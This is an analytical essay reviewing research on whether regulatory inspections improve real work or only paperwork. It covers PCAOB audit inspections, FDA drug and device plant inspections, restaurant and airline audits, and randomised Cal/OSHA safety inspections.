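Daniel Aobdia, an accounting researcher, spent two years as a fellow at the PCAOB and obtained the names, unavailable to outsiders, of the companies whose audits led to findings. His study, *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018), uses inspections from 2003 to 2013. For the eight largest audit firms, he also had the hours worked by each grade of staff from 2008 to 2013.

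Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), an article from Aobdia's business school, reports that in the year after a Part I finding, the forerunner of today's Part I.A deficiency, hours on the same client rose by 9% compared with uninspected audits, and partners' hours by 20%. Two years later, the client's restatements were less frequent. Quality improved most when inspectors had also criticized the firm's firm-wide quality control. Auditors also worked longer on uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a finding on another client.

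Aobdia concludes that the findings are "more than just documentation", because firms would not use their most senior people just to improve the paperwork. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that firms respond only with clerical work, but partners also review and rewrite the memos that inspectors will read. If, for illustration, an audit takes 10,000 hours and a partner works 500 of them, the increases come to 900 hours, only 100 of them the partner's. The data do not show how the staff spent the other 800 hours, or whether the partner spent the 100 questioning the client or editing memos.

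The fall in restatements is stronger evidence of better auditing, but it could have other causes. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, and some unusually bad years would have been followed by better ones anyway. Aobdia also found that after a finding, clients of the larger firms were more likely to leave, and the firms were more likely to drop difficult clients. Losing difficult clients can improve a firm's record even if its audits get no better.

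When inspectors reviewed an audit and issued no Part I finding, however, its quality declined the next year, and the team's hours dropped two years later. Aobdia suggests that teams relax because a pass makes another inspection the following year less likely. A firm may also conclude from a pass that it has been doing more than the standard requires, which is expensive if clients don't pay for the extra work. Firms that specialised in the client's industry did not cut back, perhaps because their clients had chosen them for better work.

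In Aobdia's data, 72% of inspected audits passed, and inspectors examined about 50 of the roughly 1,000 audits that each of the largest firms carried out in a year. At those rates, a firm would receive about 14 findings and 36 passes, so more of its inspected audits would get worse than improve. Aobdia still thinks the net effect is positive. That judgement depends heavily on the other 950 audits, where the threat of inspection and the lessons from other people's findings would have to produce most of the benefit.

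The decline after a pass fits deterrence theory better than it fits decoupling. If hours on the audit were only for show, the quality of the accounts would be unlikely to decline when auditors felt safer from inspection.

### Teams that knew which audit would be inspected

An auditor who can guess which audit an inspector will choose can concentrate on doing that one well. In a survey of 107 partners of large firms, the partners said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would select, or in which year. The Center for Audit Quality lists some of the factors the PCAOB considers, including the firm's past results and the inspection history of individual partners, which a partner might use to estimate the odds.

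Large audit firms also inspect a sample of their own completed audits, and the ratings matter to the partners who led them. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* (2023) found that the selections were often predictable. An earlier version, *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, reported that partners could foresee both when an inspection was coming and which client it would concern. The team then concentrated its effort on that client's audit. Even the quality review partner, a second partner who checks the audit before it is signed, worked harder on it.

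The extra effort made a favourable rating more likely. Aobdia and Petacchi also found some evidence that the client's accounts improved in the year of the inspection, so the teams were not only improving their paperwork. But effort returned to its earlier level after a good rating. The firm got one better audit, but the rating made the partner's other audits, which had not received the same attention, look better than they were.

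After a bad rating, teams put more effort into the same client's later audits. This improved the client's accounts if the PCAOB had not judged the firm's internal inspection programme deficient. In firms with a deficient programme, teams also worked harder after criticism, but the study does not report the same benefit to the accounts, so hours worked may not be a reliable measure of audit quality. Perhaps the internal inspectors in those firms criticised the wrong things, or accepted more documentation as a fix. The study cannot separate these explanations, but either would mean that an organisation can work harder in response to a finding without improving the result much.

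In the Kellogg Insight article, Aobdia recommends more random inspection. Random selection would make it harder to prepare one audit at the expense of others, and a team that had just passed could not assume it was safe. But inspectors who choose at random spend more of their time on audits with little wrong with them. The PCAOB's staff describe random selection in 2024 as one of several ways to make inspections less predictable for firms.

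### Whether findings track mistakes in the accounts

A firm's efforts to avoid findings will make accounts more accurate only if findings are related to accuracy. Aobdia tested this with the confidential inspection data. An early version of that research, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, covers 3,997 inspected audits from 2003 to 2012, 27% of which received a Part I finding. The probability of a finding was 11% higher when the client restated its accounts and 7% higher when the client's profit was barely above zero, which often makes researchers suspect that managers have adjusted the figures.

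Inspection findings contain some information about the accounts, but not much. All the public measures together explained between 6% and 15% of the likelihood of a finding. In the published paper, *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019), Aobdia compared fifteen academic measures with the results of both PCAOB and internal inspections, and only three were significantly associated with both.

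The weak relationship between inspection findings and errors in published accounts could mean that most findings are about paperwork. Another explanation, from Aobdia, is that published accounts reflect the company's bookkeeping as well as the auditor's checking. If the company keeps its books scrupulously, a careless audit will leave no trace in the accounts. Inspectors also look only at selected areas of an audit, so they may miss a bad test elsewhere that does lead to an error.

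Aobdia's results weaken some of the evidence from the studies of foreign auditors. Lamoreaux counted going-concern opinions as a sign of good auditing, but Aobdia found that audits with such an opinion were more likely to receive a finding. Auditors may do less work once they have warned investors that a company may fail, because the warning protects them in court. Failing companies may also be harder to audit. An increase in warnings is therefore weaker evidence of better audits than it first appears, though Lamoreaux's other two measures do not have this problem.

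Public inspection reports give outsiders mixed evidence about a firm's audit quality. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* (2013), tested whether firms with bad reports did worse audits in the period inspected. Among small firms, which the PCAOB inspects every three years, clients of firms with deficient reports had higher abnormal accruals, and clients of firms with seriously deficient reports were also more likely to restate their accounts. Going-concern opinions showed no such pattern. For the large firms inspected every year, the measures gave conflicting results, and the reports did not distinguish better auditing from worse. The study tests whether findings identify poor work, not whether they improve it. Inspections also cover only a sample, and a report on, say, fifty of a firm's thousand audits may be a poor guide to the rest.

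#### The case for judging auditors by accuracy

Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue in *The State of Audit Quality* (2025) that regulators should measure audit quality by how accurately audits identify material errors, which they think regulators fail to do now. They reason that an audit exists to tell investors whether the accounts are materially right, and that procedures matter only as a means to that. By this standard American auditing is in very good condition, because the rate of serious restatements since 2007 has been well below 5%, a common rule of thumb for acceptable audit risk.

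They support the definition with an experiment on people who hire auditors. Seventeen members of company audit committees each made twelve choices between two imaginary audit teams. A team's record of accurate opinions influenced their choices more than its inspection record did, though good communication mattered about as much as accuracy. The sample was small, and audits also protect people who don't sit on audit committees.

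The counts of findings and restatements seem to favour their argument. Between August 2004 and July 2021 the PCAOB judged 4,412 audits deficient, and its inspections uncovered 233 restatements, or about one for every nineteen deficient audits. NACD, an association of American company directors, cites a narrower count by the Center for Audit Quality, covering annually inspected firms from 2009 to 2022. Of 4,668 inspected audits, 1,451 were deficient and 37 led to a restatement of the most serious kind. NACD concludes that inspection confirms the auditor's opinion 99% of the time. That goes too far, because an opinion that an inspector found to have too little evidence remains unsupported even if nobody then finds an error.

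Doxey and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which one auditor does no work and signs a standard clean opinion, while another does a thorough audit and signs the same opinion. If both companies' accounts happen to be right, both auditors are equally accurate. If only 2% of companies made a material error in a year (an invented figure), an auditor who did nothing would be right 98% of the time. Doxey and colleagues reply that people object to the idle auditor because such an auditor would miss errors in the long run, so the objection is really about accuracy. That answers the question of definition, but a low error rate across the market still does not show how much the auditors contributed to it.

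It also leaves out the errors that nobody discovers, and estimates of these vary widely. One study suggests that 41% of companies were materially misstating their accounts before the reforms of 2002. Another puts the share of chief executives who misstate earnings at between 2% and 22% a year. In an anonymous survey designed to let executives admit fraud indirectly, the estimated share was 12.4% over five years, with an error range of 1.2% to 23.6%. Doxey and colleagues think such estimates depend on strong assumptions, and they reasonably ask why risk-based inspections do not find more errors if errors are so common. Part of the reason may be that inspectors cannot check the company's books.

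### What accruals, restatements and fees leave out

Most of these studies infer audit quality from what a company or its auditor publishes, and none of the usual measures can show how much of an improvement came from better testing and how much from better record-keeping.

Abnormal accruals can fall because an auditor challenged a doubtful estimate, or because managers expected a challenge and became cautious. They can also fall because managers met their profit target another way, such as by cutting research spending, in which case cleaner accounts would partly result from worse business decisions. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) studies this last possibility using the start of inspections in foreign countries.

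Restatements are closer to what investors care about, but they come late and only if somebody finds the error. They are also rare, so a firm could weaken its testing for several years before the effect appeared in its restatements. A restatement can show that an error got past the auditor, but not whether the auditor skipped a test, designed it badly, or did everything reasonable and was deceived.

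Audit fees and hours measure effort, so both rise when auditors write more, even if they do no more testing. To tell how much of the extra effort went into testing, a researcher would need time sheets that separate testing from writing up.

Inspectors believe that inspections lead to both better audit work and better documentation, while auditors' own accounts emphasize documentation more. Hanlon and Shroff surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* (2022), and the inspectors reported effects ranging from changes in documentation to the removal of partners. They also thought auditors responded partly to avoid public criticism, which could equally motivate better work or better record-keeping.

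### The fall from 26% to 8%

The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the four largest American firms was 26% in both the 2022 and 2023 inspection cycles, before the drop to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The results for 2023 and 2024 covered many other firms, and PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) shows that they did not all improve equally:

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 |
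|---|---|---|
| Four largest US firms | 26% | 20% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the four largest | 34% | 26% |
| Other annually inspected US firms | 53% | 52% |
| Firms in global networks inspected every three years | 35% | 26% |
| Other firms inspected every three years | 67% | 61% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% |

Some of the 2024 figures were estimates because the PCAOB had not finished every report. PCAOB staff attributed the improvement at the larger firms to more in-person work, more training for inexperienced staff, closer supervision and larger central teams for audit quality. Many of these changes dated from 2023, early enough to affect the audits inspected in 2024. Most were changes to the work or its supervision, but PCAOB staff did not estimate how much each contributed.

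If inspectors had become generally more lenient in 2024, findings should also have fallen at the other annually inspected firms, where they barely changed. The decline at the largest firms that year therefore looks more like the result of something the firms did, although that could have been either better testing or better record-keeping.

The dispute is mainly about 2025. The Center for Audit Quality credits the firms with addressing issues from earlier inspections and says that only one of the 312 audits reviewed led to a restatement. This doesn't settle the dispute, because deficient audits seldom lead to restatements. One might expect a single restatement whether the audits had improved or the inspectors had become less strict.

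In September 2026, George Kramer argued on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that the improvement was too large to accept without question. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. KPMG had the worst rate of the four firms in 2025, at 13%, but this was still better than any of the four firms' rates in 2024. Extending the trend from 2022 would have given a combined rate of 17% for the four firms in 2025, or 14% if extended from 2023.

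Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck explains the fall at the four firms, and a 1 in 6,000 chance for Ernst & Young alone. The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears because he picked the firm with the most conspicuous fall. The first makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it assumes that inspectors drew similar samples in both years. Inspectors choose many audits by risk, so a change in their selection could also produce a large fall, even if neither the audits nor the inspectors' standards changed. Trend lines through two or three points are also weak evidence.

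#### A regulator under pressure

Kramer's suspicion comes from what was happening to the PCAOB. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of the Board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. A new chair and two other members took office in February 2026, and another member joined in August. One of the new members had been a senior PCAOB official, so the Board still had experience of inspections. In July 2026 a large law firm told auditors that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings.

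The dates on the reports made Kramer more suspicious. A year earlier, all four reports were dated the same day in February, and the PCAOB released them in March with a staff study of the improvement. This time the reports for Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, the one for PricewaterhouseCoopers 12 June and the one for Ernst & Young 22 July. The PCAOB released them together in August and published no comparable explanation, though the improvement was much larger. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the Board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. The firms could also have asked the SEC for a review, but the PCAOB would then normally have published a redacted report while the review continued, and none appeared.

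The dates may reflect only difficult legal arguments over a few findings, and the Board may be right when it removes a finding. But Kramer considers it even more speculative to attribute the whole improvement to four firms transforming their audits at the same time.

The timing narrows the possible explanations somewhat. Inspections in 2024 dealt mainly with audits signed early that year. If the 2025 cycle followed the same pattern, firms had finished most of the inspected audits by the spring of 2025. The new members arrived in February 2026, so they could have softened the reports but not directed the original fieldwork. If firms have since relaxed because they expect gentler inspections, the effect on their audits would appear mainly in later cycles.

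Liu and Matsuno (2026), in *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort*, a proposal for a study that has yet to report results, offer a compact way to describe the problem. In their model,

r = q × π

where r is the probability of a reported deficiency, q is the probability that the regulator detects and reports a deficiency that exists, and π is the probability that one exists. Suppose, as an invented starting point, that q is 80% and π is 25%, which gives the 20% of 2024. The 8% of 2025 could then come about in any of these ways:

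| What changed | q | π | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the audits | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Only the inspection | 32% | 25% | 8% |
| Both | 50% | 16% | 8% |

Even a reliable estimate of π would not distinguish better audit work from more record-keeping, and neither would the inputs, such as hours, that Liu and Matsuno plan to use as a rough signal of effort.

More can be learned about q. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors whether the draft inspection report differed from the final one, and request the comment forms for any deleted findings. The law lets the firms share this information with clients. A long list of deletions would suggest that the Board or the SEC had softened the results, or that the staff had overreached. A short list would rule out much of Kramer's theory, but inspectors might still have become more lenient during inspections, since a deficiency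 that nobody wrote down would appear in neither version. The 2025 results for smaller annually inspected firms would help test this, because more lenient inspectors would probably have found fewer deficiencies at those firms too.

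## Statistical studies of inspected drug plants, device plants and airlines

Researchers can judge a factory's work by its products, whereas they have to judge an audit firm's work largely from company accounts, which also depend on the company's own bookkeeping. If a plant makes faulty infusion pumps, some will fail in hospitals however complete the plant's records are. Several studies have therefore compared FDA inspection results with later recalls and shortages, which a plant can't easily prevent with paperwork alone.

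### Recalls after first and repeat visits

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) matched 4,767 FDA inspections of 2,244 medical-device plants to 2,863 recalls of those plants' products between 2000 and 2006. The FDA gives each inspection one of three grades. "No action indicated" means the investigator found little or nothing wrong. "Voluntary action indicated" means the FDA leaves the plant to correct the deficiencies itself, and "official action indicated" means the deficiencies are serious enough to warrant regulatory action.

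The researchers estimated each plant's hazard, which is roughly the chance that it has a recall today, given how long it has gone without one. They used a Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard after t days, each x is a feature of the plant or the inspection, and each β measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the hazard. The features included the grade, how often the same investigator had visited before, the number of products the plant made, the risk class of its devices and its recalls over the previous three years. A plant can have many recalls, so it stays in the model after its first.

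When the investigator was new to the plant, a good grade predicted a 31% lower risk of recall than a poor one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), a news release from Indiana University. From the investigator's second visit onwards, the grade no longer predicted recalls. Compared with the first visit, the recall hazard was 21% higher at the second and 57% higher at the third, whatever the grade. If a plant would otherwise have a 10% chance of a recall within a year (an invented figure), those increases would raise it to about 12% and 15%. The estimate for third visits is much less certain, because the data contain 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

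A grade can predict recalls even if the inspection improved nothing. If every plant with a poor grade had promptly fixed its production, those plants would have had no more recalls than the others. They had more after a first visit, which suggests that investigators had found real weaknesses and that the plants' corrective actions had not removed them all. Grades from later visits no longer predicted recalls, but recalls became more common, so it is unlikely that plants had begun to fix everything investigators found.

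### Complacency and other explanations

To explain their finding, Shah suggested that investigators become complacent at plants they know, and Siemsen suggested that plants can relax their standards when they know the investigator. The data cannot show which of these happened, or whether both did.

In an online appendix, Ball and colleagues tested several other explanations for the extra risk. To account for the possibility that the investigators who made most of the repeat visits were worse at the job, they allowed for fixed differences between investigators, and the extra risk remained. It also remained when they looked only at routine inspections, or only at inspections to check compliance.

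The researchers found no sign that the FDA assigned familiar investigators to plants because of their previous grades or recent recalls. Plants whose devices needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval did get familiar investigators more often. The model accounts for the type of approval and for fixed differences between companies, but not for every lasting difference between plants of the same company, so some of the extra risk may come from the plants themselves rather than from the investigators' familiarity with them.

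Investigators who knew a plant gave the worst grade about as often as those who did not, so they had not simply become more lenient. They could still have become complacent, as Liu and Matsuno's formula for audit inspections, r = q × π, helps explain. If plants were getting worse (a higher π) while the rate of bad grades (r) stayed level, investigators must have been missing more problems (a lower q).

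The appendix also reports that the recall hazard rose when the same investigator made consecutive inspections, but on one estimate was about 40% lower for each return after a colleague had inspected the plant in between. An investigator who returns after a colleague still knows the plant, so familiarity cannot fully explain the higher hazard. The plant may have been less sure whom to expect, or the colleague's report may have made the investigator look at the plant afresh. However, only 423 visits were returns of this kind, and consecutive visits by one investigator may sometimes reflect unresolved problems at the plant.

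Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality. Ball preferred them to counts of violations because they are "hard to manipulate", but later research by Ball and others found that managers have considerable discretion over them. Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018) reports that some managers may leave doctors to spot a detectable defect instead of recalling the device, and that some hesitate until they understand the defect's cause. Managers who decided intuitively were also influenced by how they saw their firm's relationship with the FDA, according to Today's Medical Developments (2018). A manager on good terms with a familiar investigator might therefore be more willing to announce a recall, so some of the increase in recalls might reflect greater candour rather than worse devices.

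#### Restaurants that know their inspector

Restaurant inspections show more closely how a business adapts to a particular inspector. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, analysed 426,831 inspections of Florida restaurants by 358 inspectors. Inspectors on their first visit to a restaurant reported an average of 9.4 violations, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. The number fell sharply when the same inspector returned, then jumped when a new one took over.

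Jin and Lee found two reasons for this. Inspectors differ in strictness and in what they care about, so a restaurant that expects the same person back concentrates on that person's favourite items. Inspectors also pay less attention once they think they know where a restaurant's problems are. After allowing for inspectors' individual preferences, a new inspector still reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Jin and Lee attribute this remaining gap mainly to attention. Bribery is an unlikely explanation because restaurants had little to gain from it. Only 1.6% of routine inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861.

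A restaurant that cleans whatever its inspector likes to check may neglect something more dangerous. This is a version of the multitask problem in which the measured task is part of the substantive work. Training all inspectors to the same standard would reduce the incentive to cater to one person's tastes, but it would not keep an inspector's attention from flagging. Sending a different inspector would help with both. The study counts violations, not cases of food poisoning, so it cannot show how much diners would benefit.

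### What rotation might save

Ball and colleagues estimated that if the FDA never sent an investigator back to the same device plant, there would be about 100 fewer recalls a year, a reduction of 20%. The extra travel would cost $800,000. Ball thought the FDA had enough investigators to follow this rule over a normal career. The team also considered a milder rule that would only stop investigators from inspecting the same plant twice in a row, but found that never sending them back would bring the greatest benefit.

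The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, which the study does not establish. It also looks high compared with a rough calculation from the study's figures. If every visit carries the same underlying risk, with 21% added for each of the 1,285 second visits and 57% for each of the 285 later ones, removing the added risk would prevent about 8% of recalls. On these figures, a 20% reduction would be possible only if nearly all recalls followed repeat visits. The researchers' calculation may include effects that this one omits, but even an 8% reduction would prevent about 40 recalls a year, at a travel cost of $20,000 per recall prevented.

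Rotating investigators among plants gives up their knowledge of a particular plant but keeps the skills they learned elsewhere. In the device study, experience at other plants had no clear relationship with recalls, but research on drug inspections suggests that skill affects what investigators find. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a draft paper by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, examined more than 14,000 FDA inspections of about 3,700 plants. After allowing for differences between plants, some investigators were 30% more likely than the median to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Investigators' training and how often they did inspections explained part of the variation.

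According to an article in Pharma Manufacturing on Macher's early results, investigators were 7% more likely to detect a breach after the FDA's basic drug course than before it. Those who had done few drug inspections in the previous year found fewer breaches when they returned to drug work. But none of these studies separated production defects from gaps in records, so better-trained investigators may have found more of either.

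### Too few experienced investigators

High turnover already brings new investigators to many drug plants. The GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDA's vacancies for drug investigators had risen from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. The main group of investigators, with about 230 positions, gained 105 people and lost 105 between the start of fiscal year 2022 and June 2024. Its turnover was 22% in both fiscal years 2022 and 2023, more than twice the rate in the FDA's inspection office as a whole.

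As of May 2024, about 63% of the agency's investigators had joined within the previous five years. New investigators usually need two or three years of experience before they can inspect foreign plants alone, and 36% of the main pool had not yet reached that point. Senior investigators also had less time for inspections because they were training the newcomers. A new investigator offers the fresh perspective that Ball and colleagues recommend, but may notice a missing signature more easily than a badly designed sterility test.

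Most of the people who left the main pool stayed at the FDA, often in jobs with less travel. Officials called travel the biggest cause of departures, citing an investigator who spent 41 hours in transit to an inspection in China. Rotation would add to investigators' travel if it sent them farther from home. The $800,000 estimate covers only travel for device inspections and leaves out the cost of replacing people who resign because of the travel.

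The GAO recommended that the FDA make plans to deal with travel, workload and work-life balance, as it was already doing for pay and training, and the FDA's parent department agreed. The number of inspections has since recovered. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that routine and for-cause drug inspections rose from 522 in fiscal year 2022 to 972 in 2024. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites an FDA annual report that gives 1,248 for 2025, close to the 2019 figure of just over 1,300 in FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. These totals are lower than the GAO's because they exclude inspections before a drug's approval. They also don't show how experienced the investigators were, which matters if newcomers are slower or notice less.

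### How routines decay between inspections

A plant may also get worse because it has not been inspected for a long time. Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, used years of FDA inspection records from drug plants around the world to study how well staff follow quality routines, such as the steps for cleaning a tank or checking a batch before release. They found that staff tended to follow these routines less closely over time and that an FDA inspection halted the decline. The size of the decline varied a good deal between plants.

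Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that "people inevitably get complacent about following steps". Deterrence theory instead assumes that managers weigh the risk of being caught. A manager who cared only about that risk would follow procedures more closely as the next inspection approached, so longer gaps between inspections would not necessarily produce worse results. A gradual decline looks more like inattention, though a manager who expected no inspection for years could produce the same pattern.

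Mergers also appeared to speed up decay, while acquisitions appeared to halt it. Anand argues that after a merger people compete for control and worry about their jobs, whereas in an acquisition a healthier company usually buys a weaker one and brings better quality systems with it. Both explanations are plausible, but healthy companies may also choose to buy plants they expect to improve.

In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Siemsen drew on the results to recommend that the FDA give priority to plants that have gone longest without an inspection, and that it inspect after any merger. Siemsen also recommended that companies hold mock inspections, with senior managers taking part. In a commentary in the same publication, the economist Richard Manning noted that firms with several plants had less decay than those with one, but that the data could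 not show whether makers of cheap generic drugs were especially prone to it.

Decay is itself measured by inspection results. An investigator who arrives after four years has more records to check for gaps than one who arrives after a year, even if the staff are equally careful. Some apparent decay could therefore be gaps that have accumulated in the records, and some apparent renewal could be staff catching up on paperwork. The way the FDA selects plants probably biases the results in the opposite direction. It considers a plant's recalls and compliance history when choosing where to inspect, so the plants it leaves alone longest are often those it considers safest. If they still do worse after a long gap, the decay may be stronger than it looks.

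It is harder to say whether an inspection finding slows later decay. *Erratum*, by Anand, Gray and Siemsen, corrects one estimate in their original table from −0.037 to 0.037. The estimate concerns how the effect of time since the last inspection varies with a voluntary-action grade. The correction does not alter the main result about decay, but it is a reason not to rely on the original table for claims about how plants respond to milder findings.

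The pandemic made the gaps between inspections much longer. Emily Cuddy and colleagues found that plants complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023), which describes their *Health Affairs* study. The share of worst grades also jumped during the pandemic, but this is weaker evidence that compliance decayed, because the plants that the FDA still visited were nearly twice as likely as the others to have a record of problems. Cuddy and colleagues recommended hiring more investigators, partly to shorten the gaps and partly to make rotation possible.

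### Harsh grades and drug shortages

A plant that changes production in response to a finding may have to slow or stop a line temporarily. Only adding records should neither interrupt supply nor make production more reliable. Shortages can therefore help distinguish the two responses, but researchers have disagreed about whether findings lead to more shortages or fewer.

In 2016 the GAO found that plants with the worst FDA grade tended to develop shortages soon afterwards. Corrective actions may disrupt supply, or badly run plants may both fail inspections and fail to deliver. A simple comparison of plants with good and bad grades cannot distinguish between these explanations.

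Wang, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, tried to separate the effect of a plant's inspection grade from the effect of its underlying quality. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that affects a plant's grade but has no other connection with shortages. In a simplified example, chance decides whether a plant gets a strict or a lenient investigator. Equally good plants would then receive different grades, and a later difference in shortages would be an effect of the grade.

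Their results were the opposite of the GAO's. Gies Business (2025), the business school of two of the authors, reports that the worst grade made a plant 96.4% less likely to have a shortage in the following 12 months, and the middle grade 77.2% less likely. Wang's explanation is that plants usually fix their processes and become more consistent once an inspection exposes quality problems. This is some of the better evidence that findings change the work itself, because new paperwork alone does not make a production line reliable.

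The effect is large enough to warrant caution. A plant with a 10% chance of a shortage (an invented figure) would have a chance of less than 0.4% after the worst grade, a remarkable improvement within a year. Instrumental-variable estimates can be badly wrong if the instrument affects the outcome by another route. In the simplified example, that would happen if the FDA sent its strictest investigators to plants whose suppliers were already in difficulty. The reduction is larger after a worse grade, which makes the direction of the effect more credible but would not remove this kind of bias.

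Wang and colleagues conclude that the FDA need not avoid giving its worst grade for fear of causing shortages. Their result also fits deterrence theory, since the worst grade carries the greatest threat of further action. But plants with that grade also have the most serious faults to learn about, so the result does not show whether the threat or the information about faults explains it.

### Airline audits and rare accidents

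Two well-known international audits supplement national inspections of airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, audits governments and scores each on how fully it has implemented the elements of a working safety-oversight system. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which covers an airline's own management and operations.

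Comparing these results with accident rates can easily mislead. Countries with high scores are often richer than those with low scores, and may have better airports, newer aircraft and better-paid mechanics. Airlines that seek IOSA registration may already be safer than those that do not. Either difference could explain lower accident rates even if the audits changed nothing. The UN scores are also a less direct measure of airline safety, because they concern the government that supervises the airlines. A government could improve its score by passing a regulation that its inspectors never enforce.

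Comparing the same airlines before and after an audit would avoid this problem, but few airlines have enough accidents for the comparison. An airline with 200,000 flights a year and a risk of one fatal accident per five million flights would expect one every 25 years. No fatal accidents in the ten years after an audit would therefore be the most likely result whether or not the audit had worked.

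Pooling data across airlines helps less than one might expect. The table shows how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes that airlines make 40 million flights a year worldwide, that audited airlines make half of them, that the other airlines have one fatal accident per five million flights, and that the two groups are otherwise identical.

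| True reduction in accidents from the audit | Fatal accidents needed in the data | Years of world flights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 630 | 88 |
| 30% | about 250 | 37 |
| 50% | about 70 | 11 |

An audit that prevented a fifth of fatal accidents would be extremely valuable, but its effect would take most of a century to detect, and aircraft, training and air traffic control would all change during that time. With so few accidents, a study that finds no significant effect of an audit is weak evidence that the audit does nothing. Ball and colleagues, by contrast, had 2,863 recalls from only seven years.

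Researchers can get more data by counting less serious events, such as unstable landings or engine shutdowns. But some of these are counted only if crews report them, and a good audit may encourage reporting, so reported incidents could rise while flying becomes safer. Flight recorders avoid much of this problem because they record a steep approach whether or not the pilot reports it. A fall in recorded events after an audit would therefore be better evidence that the flying had changed than a fall in the number of audit findings.

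## Randomised inspections and laboratory experiments

Regulators mostly inspect places they already suspect, which makes the effect of an inspection hard to measure. A factory that has just had a serious accident will probably have fewer injuries the next year even without an inspection, because such bad years seldom come twice in a row. If the accident prompted the inspection, a before-and-after comparison wrongly counts this likely improvement as an effect of the inspection. Comparing inspected factories with uninspected ones can instead make inspection look useless or even harmful, because the inspected ones usually have more injuries to begin with.

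Both problems disappear if inspections are assigned at random, because the inspected and uninspected groups then differ on average only in whether they were inspected. Three large field studies have used random assignment, but they concern workplace safety in California and industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiments on auditors took place in laboratories or asked auditors about their plans. Any conclusions about drug plants and airlines have to rest on analogy.

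### Random visits to Californian workplaces

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not inspected. All were single-site firms. The researchers matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when several qualified.

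Annual injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, according to Levine's testimony to a House subcommittee (2012). Some evidence suggested that the improvement lasted at least five years. Since costs fell much more than injuries, the average remaining injury must have cost roughly 18% less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The firms' injury insurance claims averaged about $25,000 a year, so the saving averaged about $6,600 a year per firm.

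Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs, pay or sales. The sales estimate is imprecise, however, and is compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The researchers took their injury figures from insurance claims because inspections change employers' injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order the employer to record more. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled. The increase came mainly from better records, but anyone relying on the logs might have concluded that enforcement was injuring workers.

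Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised trial, but the Department of Labor rates its causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they built a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list, and a few of the skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

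Workers at the inspected firms were hurt less often, so the firms must have changed something in the workplace, not just written procedures that nobody followed. Levine suggests that employers may have fixed the faults that inspectors cited, learned from the inspectors or become more alert to danger, but the data cannot separate these explanations. Because only the visits were randomised, not the findings, some of the benefit may have come from visits that produced no findings.

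The result applies better to drug plants, where investigators can also watch the work, than to audits. The incentives also differ, since an employer who fits a guard to a saw saves money on injuries, while an auditor who checks a company's inventory more carefully mostly protects investors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat requires certain heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the factory does not choose or pay the auditor in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered all 473 factories subject to the requirement around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities.

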